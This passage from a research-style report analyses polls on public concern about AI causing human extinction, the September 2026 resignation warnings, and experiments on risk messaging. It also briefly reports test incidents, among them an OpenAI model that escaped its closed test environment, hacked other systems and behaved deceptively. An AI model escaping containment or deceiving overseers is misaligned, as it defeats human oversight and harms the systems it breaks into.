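| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

With samples of about 1,100, a difference of less than about five points between two polls could easily be chance. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% were both larger than that, but the two-point rise after June 2025 was not.

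The first reading may have been unusually high. Less than two weeks earlier, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had put the danger in the news, and YouGov asked about extinction last in a set of three questions. If the first reading was unusually high, the later fall was partly a return to normal.

In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it, compared with 36% of people overall, so the worry doesn't come mainly from those who know little about it. People were rating their own knowledge, though, and those who are already worried may read more about AI.

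In early 2026 YouGov also asked about technology in general, and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, since AI is a technology, but the difference is within sampling error. The similarity of the two figures suggests that most people who fear that a technology will end the human race are thinking of AI.

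### Views of AI in general

Pollsters have also repeatedly asked whether AI is good or bad for people, without mentioning extinction. The table combines figures from YouGov, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and two Quinnipiac University polls: *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, and one released on 30 September.

| Share of Americans who gave this answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, before September | September 2026 |
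|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | 34% | 47% | 46% | – |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% | – |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 56% | 70% | – |
| Concerned about losing own job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov, workers only) | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% | – |

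Gallup's series, like the extinction series, fell after 2023 and then returned to its 2023 level. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, the highest in the series for that age group.

The polls don't show exactly when the mood changed. On YouGov's question about society, almost all of the rise came between December 2024 and June 2025. Quinnipiac found a large rise between April 2025 and March 2026, but it didn't poll in between, so most of that rise could also have come in the first few months.

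Single polls from early 2026 are consistent with these levels, allowing for differences in their answer options. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that 40% expected a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% a positive one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 42% expected a negative effect on the United States over ten years and 17% a positive one. YouGov's figures that spring were 46% negative and 31% positive. Both Pew and Annenberg let people say the effects would be equally positive and negative, and almost a third did. YouGov's middle option was "neither positive nor negative", which only 17% chose, so more people answered either positive or negative.

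### ChatGPT, the 2023 statement and fear for jobs

YouGov's American series began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't be used to measure ChatGPT's effect on opinion. In Britain, where YouGov had tracked the question for six years, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023 (YouGov 2023). ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction all came within about seven months, so their effects can't be separated in the British figures.

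In the United States, polls show no lasting rise in concern about extinction from AI after the expert statement of May 2023. The share of people concerned was 46% the month before and 43% six months after, though it may have risen for a few weeks in between. Concern then declined. This resembles the stage in Downs's issue-attention cycle when people lose interest in an unsolved problem, but it could also reflect two years of using chatbots without a disaster.

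The timing of the recovery in 2025 does not fit the most obvious explanation, fear for jobs. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, while concern about extinction was rising. Workers' concern about their own jobs hardly changed in YouGov's polls from 2023 to 2026.

Job fears tracked concern about extinction better the following year, though still not closely. By spring 2026, 41% of workers expected fewer jobs in their industry. Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Over the same year, concern about extinction rose by only two points.

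Data centres gave people a local reason to dislike AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Quinnipiac had found 65% opposed in March, and Annenberg found 49%, with 30% taking a neutral option. When Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these concerns extinction, although people who resent the industry may also be quicker to believe warnings about it.

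### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He also warned that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Associated Press, via ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

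Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had written that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

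Company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon joined in, calling for slower development of advanced AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk within days of the resignation. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the issue, but journalists noticed it too. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits Coxon with drawing public attention to AI safety. President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage.

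These warnings met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. They were sudden, and officials and the public heard them at the same time. But they revealed no new harm to a particular place or community, and nobody had died. Who gave the warnings may explain some of the attention they received. People usually expect a company to play down its product's dangers, so a warning from inside one can seem more credible than the same warning from a campaigner.

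### The autumn polls

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in the weeks after the warnings. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for *Politico*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute. The table gives shortened versions of their questions and Quinnipiac's.

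| Poll | Dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico* | 13–15 September | How large is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
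| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac's 73% is far higher than the 45% YouGov found concerned in the spring, but much of the difference comes from the questions. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with. YouGov's respondents filled in a web form that offered "not sure", and 18% chose it. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, and only about 2% gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to about 54%. The remaining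 gap of 19 points reflects differences in wording and method, along with any real change in opinion since April.

*Politico*'s 63% includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk, and one person might use that word for a 5% chance and another for 40%. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are also hard to take literally, since presumably few of them lived as if they believed it.

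AP-NORC's 64% includes everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, whatever their reason. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), one truck driver said his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up the film *Terminator*. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

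The polls also differ on stopping AI development. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably accept a slowdown, as CBS News also found.

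### A new gap between liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI causing human extinction (45% compared with 42%). By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Democrats and Republicans began to diverge before the September warnings. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about a technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI in general. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89% and 78%, so the parties differed more in how strongly they worried than in whether they worried.

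The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the pace of AI development was 9 points in May (YouGov (2026)), 12 in July (YouGov) and 22 in late September (AP-NORC). The last increase may be exaggerated, because it compares results from two different pollsters. Other September polls also found a partisan gap. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But *Politico* found that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, only ten points fewer than Harris voters.

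Party politics is a plausible cause. Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has played down the danger and opposed a slowdown, and Democrats have little faith in his administration. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. Trump's position doesn't seem to have made conservatives less worried than they were in 2023, but it may have kept them from becoming more worried.

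AI is still less partisan than most issues. Annenberg asked early in 2026 whether Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, and this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

### How much the warnings changed

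The national recovery from 36% to 45% was complete by April, so the September warnings can't explain it. The incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests can't explain it either, because companies only began disclosing them in July. Politics, distrust of the industry and the growing abilities of AI could all have contributed, but no poll measures their separate effects.

Two general measures of opinion show no increase across September. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. In May, when every respondent gave an opinion, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In July, 11% gave no opinion and 63% said it was moving too fast, which is 71% of those with an opinion. AP-NORC's September poll found 64%.

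But the warnings were about extinction, so a question about daily life could easily miss their effect. The rise among liberals is the best evidence that they had one. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults and nobody else changed their minds, a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure. In April that figure was still no higher than in 2023, which suggests that most of the rise among liberals came after April. The evidence for this timing is weak, because sampling error in the April poll could hide a five-point rise.

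Even if liberals' views did shift after April, Coxon's resignation can't explain the whole change. Anthropic's disclosures about the test incidents continued until 9 September, the day the resignation made the news, and OpenAI released its new model GPT-6 Astra around the same time. The company heads called for a slowdown within a week. Anyone who became worried that month had probably heard several of these stories, as well as Trump's reply.

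Interviewing the same people before and after would help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center came close when it re-interviewed 1,241 of the people it had surveyed in the winter between 16 June and 19 July, according to its 2026 results file. Interviewing them again would show who changed their minds after the summer, but it still couldn't separate the effects of events that happened in the same week.

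### Priority and persistence

There is no good evidence that more people named AI as a "most important problem" after September. In June, Jain reported that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, but no pollster appears to have published a comparable figure for the autumn. The September polls asked about AI on its own. In Quinnipiac's, for example, 91% of respondents said it was important to set guardrails for AI.

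Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears comes closest to a comparison. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (20 October 2026), people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. The survey ranks fears rather than priorities, and the AI fears near the top were about politics and the economy, not extinction.

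It is also unclear whether the concern lasted into November. The *Politico*, CBS News, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls all came within about three weeks of the resignation, when coverage was heavy, and there seems to be no published November result for the extinction question. Viewers of *The Day After* thought more about nuclear war for only a few weeks. Concern about AI could last longer, because companies keep releasing new models and people use them every day, whereas most people in 1983 had no regular contact with nuclear weapons.

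### Britain and other Western countries

The September warnings also made the news in Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of them. But in May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) had already found that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Half expected its impact to be worse than a normal recession.

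Before the September warnings, a YouGov survey of several Western countries found that people in the English-speaking ones were more negative about AI than Western Europeans. This pessimism probably has little to do with extinction. In each country, only 9% to 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. The British share was therefore at most 16%, about where it stood after the 2023 jump.

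## What messages and arguments change in experiments

The polls of September 2026 can't show the effect of any one warning, because people heard several within a few days. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a message, so later differences between the groups come from the message or from chance. In the experiments so far, a few minutes of reading has usually changed people's answers by only a few percentage points.

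### How the tests compare

The best evidence comes from three studies that showed a message to some randomly chosen participants and withheld it from others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested news headlines about AI. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) used a poll to test infographics about nuclear winter. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, posted by an Oxford master's student under the name Johanna, compared fearful and hopeful articles about AI.

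Two other studies randomly varied the messages people saw, but neither had a group that saw no message. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers asked people how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, showed them one of eleven arguments and asked again. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had people choose between messages, which measures their preferences but not whether any message changed their minds.

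The remaining two studies have even weaker designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard University. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups run by a research firm. The table lists the studies roughly from strongest design to weakest.

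| Study | Participants | Message | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Five headlines about AI as an existential risk | Rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 6–7% of its length |
| Ingram | 3,000, half in the US and half in the UK | Two infographics about nuclear winter | Support for nuclear retaliation | Down 3.6 percentage points in the US and 2.9 in the UK |
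| Johanna | 1,200 in the US | A fearful article about AI | Share calling the risk "extremely high" | Up 7 points |
| AI Impacts | About 570 in the US | One argument that AI is dangerous | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 1.3 points on average, without counterarguments |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 short messages about AI | Most and least compelling message | Jobs ranked first and extinction last |
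| Kestin and Soares | 89 who came to the talk | A talk and discussion lasting about an hour | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 6 points on average |
| Engagious | Focus groups of unstated size | Scripts about AI risk | Reactions while listening | No figures |

The effects aren't directly comparable. For example, Johanna's 7-percentage-point increase covers only the share of respondents who chose the top answer on a seven-point scale, which rose from 2% to 9%.

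Several of these researchers also have a possible stake in their results. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI would kill everyone, and he co-wrote the book behind his talk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation and argues in his paper for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. Ingram's institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published his results in its *Opinion Poll Survey* (2023) with a call to educate the public about nuclear winter. Lightspeed Grants, a programme that supports work on humanity's long-term future, funded Johanna. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have no obvious stake in their result.

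### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of AI extinction warnings say the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes its view. If the critics are right, a campaign about extinction risk could leave the public less concerned about AI's other harms.

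Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the data.

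Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, they rose by 0.31, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with impact.

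These headlines don't seem to distract readers from present harms, since on most measures readers rated those harms no less serious than the control group did. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. Later studies found no reliable change in how capable of causing these harms, or how likely to cause them, readers thought AI was.

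One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11. Its reported P value implies a range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

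The experiments give good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't reduce people's concern about present harms. They can't show what happens in newspapers, parliaments and funding bodies, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual concern from institutional attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Concern and attention also diverged on climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic.

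A related complaint is that extinction talk feeds hype, which brings investment and more harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. But the paper accepts that warnings could distract people somewhat if they are very abstract, concern only systems that do not yet exist, and openly play down present harms. A headline that mentions only extinction doesn't openly play down present harms, so it doesn't test that last condition.

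### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Ingram recruited his participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In January 2023 he asked half of them, 750 in each country, how much they knew about nuclear winter. Few claimed to know a lot from any source:

| Source of knowledge | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Recent media or culture | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Recent academic studies | 1.6% | 5.2% |
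| The debate of the 1980s | 5.4% | 9.1% |

These figures exclude people who had only a vague idea of nuclear winter, so more than 10% of the public may have heard of it. They suggest that the publicity of 1983 reached more people than anything since.

The same people then looked for one minute at two infographics summarising a 2022 paper, which estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Scientists still dispute the scale of the effect, and Ingram told participants so. All 3,000 participants, including the half who had seen no infographics, then read invented news stories in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

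In the US, 21.1% of people who had not seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 17.5% of those who had. In the UK, the figures were 20.9% and 18.0%. Ingram reports these differences as falls of 16% and 13% (17% and 14% when calculated from his counts). These relative figures sound larger than the absolute change, about three people in every 100, because few people supported a strike to begin with.

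Ingram describes his main results as statistically significant, but a simple comparison of his counts reaches the usual threshold only when the US and UK data are combined (P is about 0.02), not in the US alone (about 0.08) or the UK alone (about 0.15). The infographics probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

The American result also depends entirely on Democrats, whose support for a strike was 24.6% without the infographics and 15.8% with them. Among other Americans, 62 people in the uninformed group and 65 in the informed group supported a strike. Ingram highlights governing-party voters and also found a large difference among British Conservatives, from 33.3% to 22.3%, though those percentages represent only 38 and 27 people. There is no obvious reason a famine would matter only to Democrats. A large effect in one subgroup is often partly luck, especially when researchers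 could have examined many subgroups.

Another objection is that the infographics showed deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, so people may have reacted to the direct deaths. The informed group had also just estimated how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation, which the other group had not done. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's summary of research by Koch and Wells, reports that vivid information about a nuclear attack on a city made people less likely to support one. Describing the direct effects may therefore be enough to reduce support.

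Ingram asked people what had influenced their answers, but his report doesn't give the results. The results might not have settled the matter, because one option combined "triggering global famine" with killing civilians in other countries. In a better experiment, one group would learn about the direct deaths, another about the famine, and a third about both.

### Arguments that AI could end humanity

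Explaining why AI might be dangerous changed people's estimates even less than the nuclear infographics changed support for a strike. In AI Impacts' main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If the changes were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

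One of the eleven arguments was an irrelevant claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the real arguments raised estimates less than this one did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of all. This suggests that some participants responded to being shown an argument rather than to its content.

The least effective argument, though campaigners often use it, was that experts see a substantial chance of human extinction, for example 5%. A reader of the post suggested that this figure could lower people's estimates, which is plausible because participants' median estimate was already 11%. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as the pace of change or the creation of catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a rival species with its own goals were less effective.

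The effect reversed when people also saw counterarguments. In AI Impacts' first, much smaller poll, which listed objections below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, and estimates then rose overall. The first poll had only 40 people, so its result is rough, but it suggests that a case for AI risk that persuades people on its own may fail when they also hear the other side.

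In the Kestin and Soares survey, attendees became more worried on average even though they heard some objections. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40–60% if companies developed AI largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the median answer was 60–80%. This move to the next band overstates the change, since the average rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees didn't change their answer.

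The respondents were far from typical, since 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction before the talk, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, 96% agreed, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. Some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, and there is no way to tell how many without a control group.

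The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard "a little" about it before, the average estimate rose by 12 points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the counterarguments. But they asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they knew.

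Alarming articles can change some views of AI without clearly increasing worry about humans losing control of it, the measured concern closest to extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans on Prolific excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophes and analysed the answers of 97. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control was inconclusive, perhaps because the researchers used different questions before and after.

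In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues tested the popular explanation that people fear AI because writers describe software as if it were a person. The 718 participants read neutral articles about AI that used either words such as "think" or more mechanical language. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

People report much larger changes in their own views than these surveys measure. In *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's pilot study, 79% of people said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks had made them more concerned, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. When AI Impacts compared people's estimates before and after an argument, only a fifth of the estimates had risen. The different materials may explain some of the gap, but people might also tell a researcher that a message affected them when it changed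 their views little.

### Jobs, children and a real incident

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other reasons to worry about AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. People therefore had to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could have called everything important.

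Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people don't reject every message about mass death.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but a ranking can't show that, because someone moved by all 18 messages would still have to call some of them the least compelling. With only three messages per theme, the results also depend on the wording of each message. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often.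 The three extinction messages might also have been poor examples of their theme. Even a compelling message may not lead to action. In the study's focus groups, people cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility instead of a political matter.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers remote from their own lives, but the ranking didn't test these explanations. They also treat *The Day After* as a success in changing opinion on nuclear weapons, and argue that memories of the Second World War made nuclear destruction easier to imagine. But most of the surveys from 1983 found that the film did not change people's views on nuclear policy.

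Focus groups by Engagious suggest that an actual event can make a remote danger more believable. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script. In July 2026, conservative and liberal groups heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, based on statements by company heads such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

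For the August groups, Engagious used the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, instead of the company heads. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people no longer saw talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

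The firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. News coverage between the two rounds could also have affected the groups. The incident may well have made the difference, but focus groups can't establish that. Still, the July result fits YouGov's September finding that concern had risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

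### Pairing a threat with a remedy

Health researchers have studied for decades whether frightening messages, called fear appeals, make people act. According to the extended parallel process model, a common explanation of how these appeals work, people consider both the threat (how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them) and the recommended action (whether it works and whether they are able to take it).

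If people think they can deal with the threat, the model predicts "danger control", such as getting vaccinated. If they are frightened but see no effective response, it predicts "fear control", in which they try to get rid of the fear instead of the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the risk as examples of fear control.

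Researchers disagree about how well fear appeals work, but *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses that support telling people how to face a threat. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, fear appeals seem to work better for one-time acts, such as a vaccination, than for habits. But in an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, a fear appeal that used pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

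The model predicts problems for messages about extinction, because the threat is about as severe as possible and an individual can do very little about it. People expect much more from governments than from citizens on this issue, so a message that proposes government action should seem more useful than one that asks people to protect themselves.

Johanna's experiment tested three articles about AI. The fearful article described only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three raised support for a federal AI regulator. That support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant.

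People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, as the model predicts. But this is a correlation, and people who already liked regulation may have judged it more effective for that reason. People who felt afraid were also more likely to support regulation, so the experiment provides no evidence that fear itself puts people off. The experiment used only one article of each kind, and readers found the fearful one less credible, so it is hard to separate the effect of the emotion from that of the writing quality. Johanna also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and advises caution.

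Reactions to *The Day After* fit the model only partly. The film was frightening and offered no remedy, yet Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents became more willing to join antinuclear activity instead of turning away from the subject. In the Engagious groups, people supported six policies on AI whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. People can evidently support a remedy without worrying about the threat, at least when little is said about its cost.

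### Lasting effects, behaviour and opposing messages

The results above don't show whether a message about extinction still has an effect weeks later, because participants gave their answers soon after the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a single open conversation with a chatbot in a survey shifted people's political views by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion outside the survey. This shows that a large effect in a survey can be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere, but not how fast an effect fades, because the two treatments differed in openness as well as length.

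Evidence on behaviour is almost as scarce. Hoes and Gilardi listed signing a petition for responsible AI development as an outcome, but their article reports no result for it. Johanna found that people who read the fearful or hopeful article were more likely to say they would look for information or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but no one checked whether they did. Health research has the same weakness. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and there, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

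Outside an experiment, people usually hear from both sides. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants found many of its claims about health, food and the economy unbelievable, but that doesn't show which side would persuade more people if they heard both. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, presented each option alongside its strongest objection in most policy questions, and support for oversight held up across different framings. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the objections itself. The questions also concerned policy, so they don't show whether people would still believe in the danger after hearing a rebuttal.

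In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) tested how Americans respond to conflicting arguments about using nuclear weapons. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, people's attitudes can change with the arguments they encounter in the press and with how conflicting information is presented. An experiment on AI could use the same approach, for example by giving people a warning, a rebuttal, both or neither.

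Most participants in these studies were American and the rest were mainly British, often recruited through Prolific. *Paper Summary*, by Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more awareness of the risk from AI, describes a study that tested news items about AI on American and Dutch participants. A commenter on that study warned that 74% of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi partly addressed this bias by balancing their samples for ideology. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including France, Germany and Poland, but tested their messages only in the United States. None of these experiments included people in Russia or China, although a nuclear war could begin with either country's weapons and Chinese companies build some of the most capable AI models.

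## What the evidence implies for democratic legitimacy

Messages usually shift people's answers by only a few points, so a government that waited for voters to rank extinction among their main concerns might wait for decades. Whether it can legitimately spend heavily or restrict a technology before then depends on why voters rank extinction low. They could be instructing the government to focus on other things, or they could be misjudging the issue. They could also already support action despite the low ranking, or be giving a first reaction that they would revise if they had time to study the subject.

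### The ranking as an instruction

The case for following the public's ranking is that only voters have the authority to decide what a society gives up for safety. Money spent on preventing extinction could have gone to health care or schools, and expertise can't settle how much of either to sacrifice. The ranking may also reflect a settled preference, since in experiments by Coleman and colleagues, people's estimates of the risk changed a lot while the priority they gave it hardly changed.

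The main objection is that people can rank an issue low and still want the government to act on it. Hardly anyone would name bridge inspections as a top issue, but people expect the government to inspect bridges. Respondents in the 2018 survey of Americans wanted the government to do much more to prevent extinction than they thought it was doing. The ranking may also change. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

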